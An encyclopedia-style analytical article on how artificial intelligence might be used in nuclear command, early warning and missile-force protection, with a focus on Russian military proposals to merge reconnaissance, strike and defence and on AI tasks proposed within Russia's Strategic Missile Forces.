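# Artificial intelligence in the command and protection of strategic missile forces

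## Strategic missile forces and the tasks a computer could take on

Strategic missile forces are the military branches that operate land-based, long-range nuclear missiles. Their main weapon is the intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), a rocket that carries one or more nuclear warheads above the atmosphere and releases them to fall on another continent. Russia, China and the United States each have hundreds of ICBM launchers. Military writers in all three countries want artificial intelligence (AI) to help command and protect these forces, in jobs ranging from sorting radar tracks to guarding a fence. The danger of each job depends largely on where it falls between the first sign of an attack and the firing of a missile.

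### Silos, trucks and the people who command them

A silo is a reinforced underground shaft with a heavy lid. The missile stands inside, and a crew in a separate control centre can fire it within minutes. Concrete and steel protect it against all but a close hit, and buried cables link it to its commanders. But a silo cannot move, and anyone with satellite pictures can find it. A mobile launcher is a large truck that carries the missile, tilts it upright and fires it. It has almost no armour and survives only as long as the opponent does not know where it is.

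Russia relies on both. Its missile branch is the Strategic Missile Forces (RVSN in Russian, often translated as Strategic Rocket Forces). *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the branch has about 324 nuclear-armed ICBMs, able to carry up to 1,092 warheads. In the accompanying table, *Russian nuclear forces, 2026* (2026), 198 of the missiles are on trucks and 126 are in silos, though the silos hold the heaviest types and so account for nearly half the warheads. Outside analysts believe that only three people hold the briefcases that can authorise a launch: the president, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff. One of the other two must co-sign the president's order.

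The People's Liberation Army Rocket Force operates China's land-based missiles and takes its nuclear orders from the Central Military Commission, through which Xi Jinping commands the armed forces. *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) counts 475 ICBM launchers, 320 of them silos in three new desert fields. It is unclear how many of those silos hold missiles. Their table, *Chinese nuclear forces, 2026* (2026), also lists 104 launchers for the road-mobile DF-31A and DF-31AG. China probably stores nearly all its warheads apart from the missiles, so it needs longer than Russia to prepare a launch. Analysts describe six stages: everyday readiness, three rising classes of alert, a preparatory order and the formal order to fire.

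The United States keeps all its land-based strategic missiles in silos. It has 400 Minuteman III missiles on alert, according to a USA Today report reproduced by Nuclear Watch New Mexico, a disarmament group. The Air Force operates the missiles. Only the president can order their use, and Strategic Command, the Nebraska headquarters responsible for nuclear forces, passes on the order.

### From a plume of heat to a launch

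Any such order depends on nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the people, sensors, networks and procedures through which leaders receive warning, decide, and send or withhold launch orders. Cortino and Murphy (2026), in *The United States' Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations*, describe the American requirement as "always/never", meaning that the forces must always be able to carry out a presidential order and no weapon may ever go off without one. The American system is by far the best documented, partly because Strategic Command released a redacted copy of its 2011 missile-warning procedure under freedom-of-information law. Hayes (2026), in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16*, cautions that a newer instruction may have replaced it, but thinks the main design still holds.

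Imagine, then, an ICBM rising from a silo in Eurasia towards the United States. It will land in less than thirty minutes.

Early warning is the detection and assessment of missile launches by satellite and radar. Infrared sensors on satellites detect the heat of a rocket's exhaust within minutes of liftoff. They also detect the aurora and the sun's glare, among other things, so the first task is to tell a launch from the background. Software and analysts then use the missile's position and direction to work out whether it threatens the United States or its allies, and send the result to the command centres.

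Once a missile's engines burn out, there is no plume for satellites to see, so ground radars in Alaska, Greenland, Britain and elsewhere track it through the middle of its flight. The radars also serve as a check on the satellites. The American system raises an alert only when at least two independent sensor systems report the threat, as Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025) explain in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)*. This makes false alarms less likely. Suppose, for illustration, that the satellites wrongly report an attack on one day in a thousand, that the radars do so equally often, and that their errors are independent. Both would then be wrong on the same day once in a million days, or about once in 2,700 years. This benefit depends on the errors being independent, and a faulty program that processed both streams of data could corrupt them together.

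Humans assess the alert. The commander of NORAD, the joint American and Canadian air defence command, judges whether North America is under attack, and officers at the Pentagon's command centre compare the alert with other sources. If they believe the alert is real, the president hears the assessment and the options for a reply, then decides what to do. An order to fire goes out as an emergency action message, a coded instruction to silos, bombers and submarines. The launch crews check that it is genuine and carry it out.

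Of the roughly thirty minutes a missile is in flight, the president may have only about ten to decide. Radar confirmation may take about ten minutes, because the missile must first climb above the radar's horizon. Assessing the attack and reaching the president takes about five more. Perhaps another five are needed to send and authenticate the order and get the missiles out of their silos before the warheads arrive. These are rough, unofficial estimates. A missile from a submarine near the coast could arrive in half the time or less, which might leave almost no time to decide.

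More sensitive equipment does not solve the problem, because lowering the threshold for a report reduces missed launches but increases false alarms. According to the American procedure, this balance can be adjusted, but "the anomalous report potential can never be eliminated". Hayes points out that Strategic Command sets the balance according to the threat. For short-range missiles aimed at troops abroad, it prefers speed and accepts more false reports, since these usually only make soldiers take shelter unnecessarily. For an attack on the homeland, it requires near certainty. The same satellites serve both purposes. Soviet officers faced the most dangerous kind of false alarm in 1983, when their satellites reported American missiles that did not exist.

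### Firing early or riding out the attack

A counterforce attack targets an opponent's nuclear weapons and their command system, and silos are its obvious target. A government that fears one can plan to launch on warning, firing its missiles after it detects the attack and before the warheads land. Or it can rely on a second strike, which is nuclear retaliation by the forces that survive. Mobile launchers, tunnels and missile submarines exist largely to make a second strike possible.

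Russia's published deterrence policy allows for launch on warning. The 2024 version lists "reliable data" on the launch of ballistic missiles against Russia or its allies among the conditions for using nuclear weapons. The Pentagon believes that China is also moving toward launch on warning, and cites its new silos and warning satellites. Kristensen and colleagues are less sure, because the same equipment would suit a force that meant only to disperse in a crisis and keep the option of firing quickly. They also think China's tunnels already make it impossible for an attacker to destroy every missile.

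The American and Russian governments defend the ability to launch on warning as necessary and stabilising, on the grounds that an attacker gains little by hitting empty silos. Critics such as Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association, whom Nuclear Watch New Mexico quotes from the same newspaper report, answer that vulnerable silos put a president under a "use-or-lose logic", in which a false warning could start the war the missiles were meant to prevent. Both sides appeal to strategic stability, meaning that no nuclear power has a strong incentive to strike first. They disagree about whether a deliberate surprise attack or a mistaken belief in one is the larger danger.

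AI could make an early launch more or less likely. Faster processing of sensor data might give a leader another minute or two to think. It might equally persuade planners that launch on warning is practicable when they had previously thought it too hurried. Software that reliably found mobile launchers in satellite images would weaken their owner's ability to launch a second strike, giving the owner more reason to fire early.

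### Information, strike and defence

Much of the military writing on AI and missile forces is about joining three functions: information, strike and defence. Information covers reconnaissance, warning and communications. Strike covers the missiles, the choice of targets and, increasingly, long-range conventional weapons. (Russian authors use "strategic non-nuclear deterrence" to mean deterring a major opponent with conventional and other non-nuclear weapons.) Defence covers shooting down incoming warheads, guarding the missile sites and hiding the launchers.

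Some of these functions are already joined. The upgraded American radars in Greenland, California and Britain warn of an attack and also supply the tracks that missile-defence interceptors need. Saltini and colleagues outline a further step, in which software would reorder the list of targets for a reply when a launch is detected. Russian planners have their own reason to consider the functions together. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Russia's Nuclear Weapons* (2026), Russian officials worry that American long-range conventional weapons and missile defences endanger the survival of their nuclear forces. In the scenario they fear, the conventional weapons would destroy most of the Russian missiles and the defences would intercept the rest.

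Joining the functions makes the work faster but lets errors spread further. A false track in a shared database can reach the interceptor crews, the target planners and the president's staff at the same time. A second drawback is entanglement, which Saltini and colleagues discuss. Many command systems serve both conventional and nuclear forces, so an opponent who attacks one of these systems for ordinary military reasons may appear to be preparing a nuclear strike.

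### Four kinds of program

"AI" in this literature can mean almost any software that does something clever, and the differences matter a great deal on the warning chain.

Fixed automation follows steps that engineers set in advance. If a heat signature or a trajectory crosses a given threshold, the system issues an alert, and the same input always gives the same output. Much of the American chain already works like this. Programs calculate where a missile will land, track force readiness and, once a human has decided, compose the authenticated launch message.

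An expert system draws conclusions from rules that specialists have written down. One such rule might run: if the satellites report a single launch and the radars see nothing, treat the report as a probable false alarm. Programs of this sort suit the assessment stage, where they offer decision support, meaning that they sort information, forecast or recommend options while a human decides. An officer can trace the rules afterwards. The weak point is the situation for which nobody wrote a rule. Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, say that security planners have historically preferred predictable, checkable systems, and they describe missile early warning as rule-based, with human operators validating the result. (They also credit expert systems with learning from experience. That is a wider use of the term than the one here,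 and it blurs the line with the next kind.)

A machine learning program derives its behaviour from data instead of written rules. It can recognise launchers in satellite images, predict which part of a missile will fail next, or combine reports from many sensors. NORAD's Pathfinder software, for instance, merges data from more than 300 sensors into a single picture. These are mostly peripheral jobs, in reconnaissance and maintenance, where examples are plentiful and a mistake can be caught. Assessing a nuclear attack is harder because there are no recordings of a real one. A program would have to learn from tests, exercises and simulations, and nobody could be sure how it would handle a real attack.

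Language models, which are machine-learning programs trained on large amounts of text, can summarise, translate and argue in ordinary prose. A staff might use one to condense intelligence reports, interpret an opponent's public statements or draft options for a leader. A fluent but wrong answer would do the most harm in these tasks because they are so close to the leader's decision.

For any of the four, it matters whether the system is automated or automatic. An automated system needs a human action to complete its work, while an automatic one completes it alone. Hayes gives an example of how an automated system can come to need less human action. In peacetime, American operators who warn forces abroad must take two separate actions to release a missile report, so that nobody sends one by accident. In a crisis the site commander may reduce this to one, which leaves the system automated but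 removes half of the safeguard. Writers often confuse "automated" with "automatic" when describing Perimeter, the Soviet system for retaliating after the loss of the leadership.

Officials usually promise to keep a human in the loop, meaning that a specified action cannot happen without a human decision. How much this protects against depends on which action they specify. A president may keep sole power over the launch while software selects nearly everything the president sees beforehand. The main worry then is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, especially when there are only ten minutes to check it.

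### What outsiders can know

Governments keep most of these systems secret. The public record consists largely of official doctrine, articles in military journals, interviews with commanders and procurement notices, which outsiders supplement with satellite images. Even the number of missiles is disputed. Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces' *Current status*, an independent estimate for January 2026, counts 310 Russian land-based missiles and no SS-18s. Kristensen and colleagues, by contrast, assign up to 400 warheads to the SS-18, an old heavy missile. A note from the same project as *Current status*, Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2026), describes the silo-based missiles, especially the SS-18, as the biggest open question about the Russian force.

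Software is even harder to observe, because satellites cannot photograph it. Saltini and colleagues acknowledge that they inferred parts of their account. For example, they expect the next version of a US Navy data link to include AI, although the manufacturer's description does not mention any. They also take OpenAI's and Anthropic's work with American nuclear weapons laboratories as a sign that AI is very probably entering the command system already. That may be right, but laboratory research is weak evidence that AI is being used in the warning chain.

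Official statements need the same care. In December 2025 the commander of Russia's Strategic Missile Forces, Sergei Karakaev, announced that the last Yars missile had gone into its silo in the Kaluga region. Satellite images from March 2026 showed that construction had not begun on two silos there. Since even a commander's statement about installed missiles can be wrong, a journal article proposing a neural network for a command post shows little more than what its author wants until someone reports a test or a purchase.

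## Russian proposals to join reconnaissance, strike and defence

Russian officers have argued for joining reconnaissance, strike and defence mostly in *Military Thought*, the journal of the Russian General Staff. Its contributors include serving generals and retired colonels at military research institutes. Puranen and Kukkola (2025), in *A Eurasian Paradigm of Intelligent Warfare*, read ten years of Russian military writing and concluded that the debates only partly match how the defence ministry prepares for war. While contributors predicted wars decided by superior information, the ministry kept developing weapons for limited high-tech wars and nuclear deterrence. Some contributors are professional war planners, however, and their articles deserve more weight than the rest.

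### One pool of weapons

Major General A. Sterlin, head of the General Staff's Main Operations Directorate, set out the central proposal in 2019 with two reserve colonels, Protasov and Kreidin. *Lengthening the bridge* (Massicot, 2021), written for the NATO Defense College, reviews their article and three later ones. The three officers worry about new non-nuclear threats: American missile defences, long-range conventional missiles, and the intermediate-range missiles they expected to see near Russia's borders. They think Russia can best answer these with its own non-nuclear weapons, fired from far enough away that the launchers survive.

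In a regional war, such strikes would halt the enemy's operations before anyone used a nuclear weapon. In a global war, the main target would be American missile defence, particularly ship-based interceptors. Conventional missiles would support the nuclear force by sinking the ships that carry them. If Russia destroyed enough interceptors, its nuclear retaliation could get through.

Sterlin and the colonels therefore propose putting nuclear weapons, long-range conventional missiles and ordinary forces into one "centrally managed" pool and drawing on it according to the job. Planners used to keep the three separate, each with its own tasks. In time, a single "unified strategic operation" might replace the separate war plans.

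*Russia's Evolution Toward a Unified Strategic Operation* (Reach, Demus and colleagues, 2023) examines how Russia might merge two operations that its planners have been developing. One uses general-purpose forces to keep a local war local, with the threat of longer-range strikes to discourage outsiders from joining. The other, the strategic deterrence forces operation, uses long-range missiles with conventional warheads and "a strictly limited number" of nuclear strikes. After a merger, planners would no longer have to assign each weapon in advance to a local or a regional war. Targets for the conventional strikes would include cruise-missile ships, satellites, air and missile defences, command systems and civilian infrastructure. Reach and colleagues call the merged operation notional and place it in the 2030s or later. They finished most of their research in January 2022, a month before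 Russia invaded Ukraine.

In December 2020, Colonels Evsiukov and Khriapin, of the General Staff academy's research centre, proposed the same protective role for newer weapons. Lasers such as the Peresvet could disrupt the satellites and other sensors on which missile defence depends. The Kinzhal, a ballistic missile launched from an aircraft, could destroy the air and missile defences themselves, because its speed and altitude make it hard to stop. Evsiukov and Khriapin also value the Kinzhal as a forceful option when nuclear use would be "unacceptable for political, ethical, or other reasons".

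### The missile branch's version

In a March 2023 article, Lieutenant General Igor Fazletdinov and retired colonel V. Lumpov applied this reasoning to land-based missiles. Fazletdinov was first deputy commander of the Strategic Missile Forces, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Russian military says it is developing new type of operation against US* (2023). News agencies said the article described a new way of using nuclear weapons against American aggression. The Italian defence site Difesa Online gives a much fuller account, in which nuclear retaliation is only the last of three phases.

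Fazletdinov and Lumpov fear a NATO "multi-domain operation", a coordinated attack by land, sea, air, space and cyber forces. In their scenario, covert preparation lasts for months, perhaps more than a year, while agents inside Russia find and track important targets. Then a sudden mass strike destroys at least 65 to 70 per cent of Russia's nuclear forces, American missile defences stop a further 35 to 40 per cent, and land operations finish the war. The scenario adds figures to a danger that, according to the Congressional Research Service, Russian officials fear. The two percentages add up to at least 100, so both presumably refer to the original arsenal. If the second refers only to the weapons that survive the first strike, about a fifth of the arsenal still gets through. Difesa Online notes that some Russian readers suspected the figures were meant to confuse foreign analysts.

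The proposed strategic deterrence forces operation has three phases. In the first, Russian forces defend against the air and missile attack and strike the bases it comes from. In the second, they suppress American missile defences. In the third, they retaliate with their remaining nuclear weapons. Each phase begins when the previous one has achieved its intended effect, rather than at a set time. This demands a lot of reconnaissance, which must establish during the attack whether enough interceptors are gone.

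The Aerospace Forces would lead the defence, and naval missile forces, which are more likely to survive, would form the core of the retaliation. The Strategic Missile Forces, the land-based branch, would have a role in every phase. At first their missiles would strike the enemy's missile units and stores of precision munitions, while other troops fought off saboteurs and repaired command posts and launch sites. Later their hypersonic missiles, which fly at more than five times the speed of sound, would help break through the enemy's missile defences. Fazletdinov and Lumpov want the branch to create new "breakthrough" units for this, as part of what they call pre-nuclear deterrence. Russia would announce the units once they were ready, because they could deter an enemy only if it knew about them.

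The article combines strike with defence. TASS's *Russia working out new military response against potential US aggression* quotes the article's call for "strategic offensive and defensive, nuclear and conventional armaments". The article covers information less, mainly as a matter of suppressing the missile shield's electronics. Difesa Online's long account mentions no role for AI.

### Why planners like the idea

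Much of the appeal of combining strike and defence is that their effects multiply. The number of warheads Russia could deliver in retaliation is the size of its arsenal multiplied by the share that survives the first strike and by the share of survivors that gets past the opponent's defences. If, for illustration, Russia has 1,000 warheads, 30 per cent survive and 60 per cent of the survivors get through, it delivers 180. Better air defence and hiding might raise the surviving share to 45 per cent, increasing the total to 270. Strikes on interceptors might instead raise the share getting through to 80 per cent, increasing the total to 240. Doing both would deliver 360, twice the original number. That is a gain of 180 warheads, compared with 150 if the two separate gains were added together.

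A common pool also lets a planner choose whether to use a conventional missile against an airfield, which would protect Russian launchers, or against a missile-defence radar. A commander responsible only for air defence would always pick the airfield.

Speed is another attraction. Fazletdinov's first phase works only if Russian missiles reach enemy missile units and ammunition stores before the enemy has launched most of its munitions, so the time between finding a target and firing at it must be short. Valery Gerasimov, the chief of the General Staff, has said that AI will make reconnaissance and targeting two and a half times as efficient and double the accuracy of strikes. Massicot reports no trial supporting these predictions.

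Non-nuclear strikes would also widen the choice of actions short of nuclear war. Sterlin and the colonels say such strikes would keep the nuclear threshold from falling to the level of local wars, and Massicot thinks they could raise it. In April 2021, General Salyukov, the commander of the Ground Forces, and Colonel Shigin added that new ground-launched conventional missiles would spare Russia's heavy bombers. These bombers carry both conventional and nuclear cruise missiles, so one lost on a conventional mission is also lost to the nuclear force.

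### Distance cybernetic weapons

Two retired colonels, G. Vokin and M. Makarov, brought AI into the argument in August 2020, when they proposed a new class of weapon in *Military Thought*. They called it the "distance cybernetic weapon" and described it as a combination of missile technology, aviation, robotics and electronics. It would travel as far as a long-range missile, potentially anywhere in the world, and deliver combat robots instead of a bomb.

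Vokin and Makarov start from two weaknesses of the ballistic missile. Its path is predictable, so defenders can work out where to intercept it, and it suits only fixed targets, such as cities and power stations. If a mobile launcher drives off at 40 kilometres an hour just as a missile is fired at it from half an hour's flight away, it could be anywhere within 20 kilometres when the warhead lands, an area of more than 1,200 square kilometres. A conventional warhead aimed at its old position would almost certainly miss.

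To search that area, the proposed weapon's winged carrier would manoeuvre past the defences. The carrier or its robots would then scan the ground and compare what they found with their assigned mission. On-board "neurocomputers", machines that run neural networks, would recognise targets, choose the most valuable one within reach and switch if a better one appeared. Vokin and Makarov also foresee carriers that scout beyond the horizon, hunt ships and submarines, lay mines, or bring ammunition and medicine to Russian troops. Their proposal was a concept, and Massicot reports no prototype.

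Their boldest claim is that such weapons could be so effective that "it will not be necessary to use nuclear weapons". This is reasonable for some targets. Planners may assign a nuclear warhead to a radar or a launcher only because no conventional weapon could find it or hit it precisely enough. A robot that could do both would make the nuclear warhead unnecessary.

Deterrence requires more than that, because it rests on the threat of damage that an opponent could not bear. On this point Sterlin, Protasov and Kreidin disagree with Vokin and Makarov. They point out that nuclear weapons do widespread and permanent damage at a lower cost, and that non-nuclear weapons complement them but are "not a rational military-economic alternative". The supply of non-nuclear weapons is also a problem. Reach and colleagues found that Russia probably had too few long-range conventional weapons to keep up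 a campaign across Europe, and that leading Russian experts regarded such weapons as auxiliary. For the experts' view they cite a 2021 article by Protasov, Kreidin and a third author. If Russia has too few ordinary cruise missiles, it would have even fewer intercontinental robot carriers.

The war in Ukraine has probably made Russian planners even more doubtful that Russia could destroy NATO's key forces by conventional means. Kaushal and Dolzikova (2025), in *The Evolution of Russian Nuclear Doctrine*, compared pre-war Russian writing with what Russian strikes in Ukraine achieved, and inferred this doubt from the strain on planning and reconnaissance. They had little direct evidence of what Russian officers now believe, and they admit that deducing the lessons someone else has learned is a "fraught process".

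Vokin and Makarov also consider only how the weapon could reduce Russia's need to use nuclear weapons, not how it could increase an opponent's incentive to use them. A rocket carrying robots would look the same to an early-warning satellite as one carrying nuclear warheads. The robots' proposed jobs include hunting submarines, which the United States relies on for its second strike. If the robots did this well, the United States would have a new reason to fire early.

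### Choosing a target and running a war

Even on the technical side, a program that can recognise a launcher is far from being able to manage a pool of weapons. Vasily Burenok, a reserve major general who heads the Russian Academy of Rocket and Artillery Sciences and earlier led research on using precision strikes to manage escalation, gives the clearest Russian account of the difference. *Russian Thinking on the Role of AI in Future Warfare* (Fink, 2021) summarises his April 2021 article in *Military Thought*.

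Burenok complains of a "fashionable tendency" to call any system with a few simple algorithms AI. Burenok reserves the term for computers that can make decisions under serious uncertainty, using incomplete and mixed information, while the situation keeps changing. They must also learn, improving their own software for circumstances their programmers did not foresee. Most writers on missile forces use the term more broadly, and Burenok's definition would exclude much of the software they discuss.

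By this standard, weapons are an easier case than command. A weapon has a limited task, and its designers can describe in advance most of what it will meet. Command has no such limits. Burenok argues that situations in war do not repeat themselves, so nobody can write algorithms to cover them all. Automation had so far only prepared the initial information that commanders use to make decisions.

Burenok nevertheless expects that AI could merge intelligence from many sources, forecast an opponent's actions, predict accidents at military sites and plan the delivery of spare parts. He sees software for "optimal target distribution" as one of the priorities of militaries worldwide. It would match weapons to targets and revise the plan as the battle changed, which a centrally managed pool would require. Three months earlier, Colonel General Zarudnitskiy, head of the General Staff academy, had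 credited AI with helping to bring about new forms of operation, including the one for strategic deterrence forces.

But Burenok also lists unsolved problems that cover nearly everything such software would do. Researchers still need ways to turn political and military knowledge into a form that a computer can use, and an accurate model of how commanders reason. The system must understand ordinary language, including the informal orders people give when their lives are in danger. It must plan operations from sources as different as reconnaissance reports and weather data, and keep learning as it works. Burenok ends by warning that letting a system plan its own behaviour and change its own algorithms is "a very risky path".

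### Blurred roles

If Russia had the pool and the software and began the second phase by attacking American missile defences with conventional weapons, Sterlin and Fazletdinov would call this protecting Russia's ability to retaliate. To an American officer it would look like the opening of a nuclear first strike, because an attacker who planned to fire nuclear missiles next would also want those radars and interceptors disabled.

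The type of weapon does not show whether a strike is nuclear. The Kinzhal and the heavy bombers that Salyukov and Shigin want to spare can both carry either nuclear or conventional warheads. Evsiukov and Khriapin even include the Poseidon underwater drone among the weapons that would widen Russia's non-nuclear choices, although analysts generally regard it as a nuclear weapon. Fazletdinov's breakthrough units would be part of pre-nuclear deterrence but would serve in the branch that operates Russia's ICBMs, so an opponent who saw them preparing to launch would have to guess whether the missile carried a nuclear warhead.

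Supporters of integration can reply that without it, Russia might resort to a nuclear strike sooner because it would have no options between that and a local war. On this view, each additional conventional option delays that decision. This is a serious argument, but it holds only if the opponent recognises a conventional strike as conventional. The pool makes that harder because it is meant to let weapons substitute for one another.

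In a paper reported by The Moscow Times (2021), academics of the Aerospace Forces proposed countering an American multi-domain operation by hitting critical NATO targets with aircraft, drones and hypersonic missiles before NATO could attack. This timing adds to the danger because, if both sides expect to gain by disrupting the other's strike early, each has a reason to attack first in a crisis. Kaushal and Dolzikova describe a related pressure on Russia's nuclear plans. A government that fears for its arsenal finds a small, "dosed" nuclear strike risky, because the opponent may reply by destroying the rest of the arsenal. That risk pushes the government towards using more weapons at once.

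Russian specialists know these problems. Dmitry Stefanovich, a Moscow arms-control researcher, wrote in Russia in Global Affairs in January 2025 that a state may see almost any disruptive strategic weapon as a rival's bid for unilateral advantage. According to an unsigned summary of Russian writing, posted on the study site Knowt, Vadim Kozyulin argued in 2018 that AI would blur the roles of weapons, with nuclear weapons taking on battlefield tasks and non-nuclear ones taking on strategic tasks. According to the same summary, Protasov and other defence ministry researchers warned that AI could give a state an "illusory" sense of assured superiority. If this second-hand account is right, one of the people who proposed the common pool has seen how it might go wrong.

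The warnings may not reach the people who design the operations. The European Leadership Network's *Russian thinking on AI integration and interaction with nuclear command and control* (2023) found that Russian military authors concentrate on technical questions, while international relations scholars concentrate on stability and arms control. It also found that the two groups publish mostly in different journals and overlap only occasionally.

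### Networks that fail together

To share a pool of weapons, air defence crews, missile units and the General Staff would all have to work from the same tracks and target lists. Otherwise they would waste missiles on one radar and leave another standing. Sharing this data also removes independent checks, because headquarters that use the same database will all repeat its mistakes. An enemy who broke into that database, or jammed the links to it, could disrupt both defence and retaliation in one operation.

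Russia's army has already had this problem on a small scale, as Kateryna Bondar documents in *How Russia Is Reshaping Command and Control for AI-Enabled Warfare* (CSIS, 2026). Troops in Ukraine came to depend on AlpineQuest, a map app for hikers, to mark targets and share coordinates. In early 2025 a version with hidden spyware circulated among them and sent out their locations, contacts and files. Other units coordinated attacks over Discord, a chat service for gamers, until the Russian authorities disrupted this by banning the service in 2024.

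Official systems also depend on shared software. In 2013 the defence ministry adopted Astra Linux, a Russian operating system, as the single platform for automated command, and its makers now market it for servers and weapons as well. Russian engineers can inspect and change its code, which they could not do with Microsoft Windows. But one undiscovered flaw could affect both a command post and the weapons it directs. Separate backup systems would reduce this risk but sacrifice some of the speed and savings that made integration attractive.

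### From one command system to many small ones

Since the early 2000s, the Russian military has been trying to build an automated command and control system for forces and weapons. It would link sensors, headquarters and weapons at every level, from small units to the national leadership. In the published plans, an AI component would forecast how fast troops would advance and what losses they would suffer, then suggest courses of action to the commander, who would still make the decision.

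According to CSIS, Russia no longer gives priority to building this single system. The ministry wrote standards for it over two decades but never fielded a complete version at the tactical level. CSIS blames organisation more than technology. Soviet-era state institutes are good at missiles but poor at software, and still gather requirements on paper questionnaires. Several bodies share responsibility for the data without clear accountability. An earlier battlefield network, which went into production by 2018, had unreliable links and poor resistance to jamming.

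Effort has moved instead to narrow programs that solve a problem at the front. The best example is Glaz/Groza, which appears to have been created in 2023 by developers CSIS could not identify. A drone operator places a crosshair on a target and clicks. Glaz works out the coordinates and sends them to a tablet or laptop running Groza, which calculates how to aim the gun. When the first shell lands, the operator marks the impact and Groza corrects the aim. The time from detection to impact has fallen from hours to minutes. By August 2025 many drone and artillery units were using Glaz/Groza routinely.

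This joins reconnaissance and strike as proposed in *Military Thought*, but only on the scale of a few drones and guns, and without defence. Russian assessments of AI follow the same division between weapons and command that Burenok drew in 2021. On a nine-point scale from basic research to proven use, Russian specialists rate military image and signal recognition at 6 to 9 and language processing at 1 to 3. Recognition is therefore the most credible part of the distance cybernetic weapon, at least over the short ranges at which Russian drones now use it. The language tools that a headquarters would need are still experimental.

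The CSIS evidence is strongest on the war in Ukraine. Bondar used open sources, including more than 150 Telegram channels, and acknowledges that they contain little about progress at the strategic level. The Strategic Missile Forces have their own command network, which may have advanced while the general one stalled. But Glaz/Groza improved because its users could see within minutes whether a shot had missed, and since 2025 the ministry has been collecting drone footage and strike results to train further software. There are no comparable records of a nuclear war to train a program to allocate missiles among targets such as airfields, radars and cities.

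## AI tasks proposed inside Russia's Strategic Missile Forces

Officers who write about Russia's land-based missiles mostly propose smaller jobs for AI than managing a common pool of weapons. They want it to route messages, keep mobile launchers supplied, forecast when parts will fail and help commanders choose between options. Oleg Shakirov surveyed their proposals in a 2023 report for the European Leadership Network, relying mainly on Russian military journals for the chapters about managing nuclear forces. Some details here, including a list of eight tasks and the speed figures for a 2015 supply model, come from the unsigned Knowt summary of his report and are only as reliable as that summary.

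### A definition that admits almost everything

The branch has had its own definition of military AI since at least 2009, in the *Encyclopaedia of the Strategic Missile Forces*. Stefanovich, in an article for the Russian International Affairs Council, translates it as a field of research in which "models, systems, and devices imitate human intellectual activity", meaning perception and logical inference. The editors divide the field into knowledge-based systems (which reason from stored facts and rules), neural networks, and heuristic search, which uses rules of thumb to find a good option when there are too many to examine. For example, nine launchers and nine field positions can be paired in 362,880 ways. A planning program could save time by immediately discarding every plan that sends a launcher over a bridge too weak to hold it.

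The encyclopaedia lists decision support, intelligent weapons and expert systems as uses of AI in the missile forces. Decision support and expert systems overlap, because an expert system is a type of program that might be used to support decisions. The editors expect an expert system to explain its conclusions, which neural networks usually cannot do in a form an officer could check.

In November 2026 Deputy Defence Minister Dmitry Shcherbinin divided military AI in a similar way. According to *Щербинин* (2026), from the ministry's television channel Zvezda, he sees it helping to command troops, control weapons and do everyday work.

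The encyclopaedia defines AI much more loosely than Burenok, who requires a machine to learn. A rule-based checklist from the 1980s imitates logical inference, so it counts as AI for the missile forces but not for him. This makes claims about existing use hard to interpret. According to the Knowt summary, the branch was already using AI in all three areas in 2009, whereas Stefanovich says only that the areas are listed under the definition. Elsewhere in the article, Stefanovich writes that elements of AI already support management decisions about strategic nuclear forces, but he does not name a system.

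The editors use "intelligent weapons" mainly to mean missile guidance. Stefanovich thinks it extremely important to distinguish software that steers a weapon from software that helps a commander. His example is the Avangard, a glider that manoeuvres towards its target at very high speed after an ICBM releases it. Guiding it from outside during flight is extremely difficult, so it needs a capable guidance system on board. He also suggests smarter decoys and random course changes to confuse interceptors. No officer can supervise any of this after launch, so people have to do their checking during design, testing and the decision to fire.

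Stefanovich expects such improvements to strengthen strategic stability as the Russian Foreign Ministry understands it, because they make retaliation more certain. But he adds that governments treat an opponent's new abilities both as a threat and as something to copy. A glider that can evade interceptors during retaliation can also evade them in a first strike.

### Eight kinds of task

In a 2021 article, Matvienko and Uvarov gave the broadest list of proposals, sorting possible uses of AI in the missile forces into eight classes. The table adds the input, output and human check that each class would need, all inferred from the nature of the work.

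| Task | Input | Output | Human check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Managing communication networks | Load, delay and damage on each link | A route for each message | Officers decide in advance which links the program may never close |
| Protecting automated systems | Logins, network traffic, changes to files | An alarm, or the isolation of a suspect computer | A security officer approves any step that would cut off a command post |
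| Designing security systems and networks | Site plans, available equipment, expected threats | A proposed layout | Engineers review and test it before building |
| Supporting daily and combat decisions | Readiness reports, intelligence, weather, orders | A forecast or a ranking of options | The commander sees the original reports and can reject every option |
| Guarding fixed sites and mobile launchers | Camera and radar data, maps | An alarm or a patrol route | A guard identifies the intruder before anyone uses force |
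| Identifying people and analysing behaviour | Faces, fingerprints, voices, habits | Admission, refusal or a warning | A second officer can confirm identity by other means |
| Processing sensor signals for weapon reliability | Temperature, pressure, vibration, electric current | A forecast of the weapon's condition | A technician tests the part |
| Entering data and recognising patterns | Documents, speech, images | Text or a label | An operator compares the result with the original |

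The time available for checking varies widely by task. Engineers can spend weeks looking for mistakes in a fence layout, but routing software chooses a path in a fraction of a second, so officers can only check the limits they set beforehand. Routing matters because the network that carries routine reports may also carry the order to launch. A program trained on peacetime traffic would learn to move large volumes of these reports efficiently, but in a nuclear war the most important message would be short and rare, and it would have to cross a network with large parts missing.

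Intrusion detection programs can produce too many false alarms. A program that examines a million events a day and wrongly flags one in every 100,000 produces ten false alarms a day, or 3,650 a year. If one real intrusion occurs that year, security officers may already have dismissed thousands of warnings. The ministry could reduce their workload by letting the program isolate computers on its own, but a false alarm could then disconnect an uncompromised command post during a crisis.

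Biometric checks expose the conflict in the American "always/never" requirement, which applies equally to Russian missiles. Refusing impostors helps prevent unauthorised launches, but refusing a genuine officer who has a burned hand or is wearing a gas mask could block an authorised order. Behavioural analysis is even harder to rely on in war because it looks for departures from a person's habits, and everyone would behave unusually on the day of a nuclear attack.

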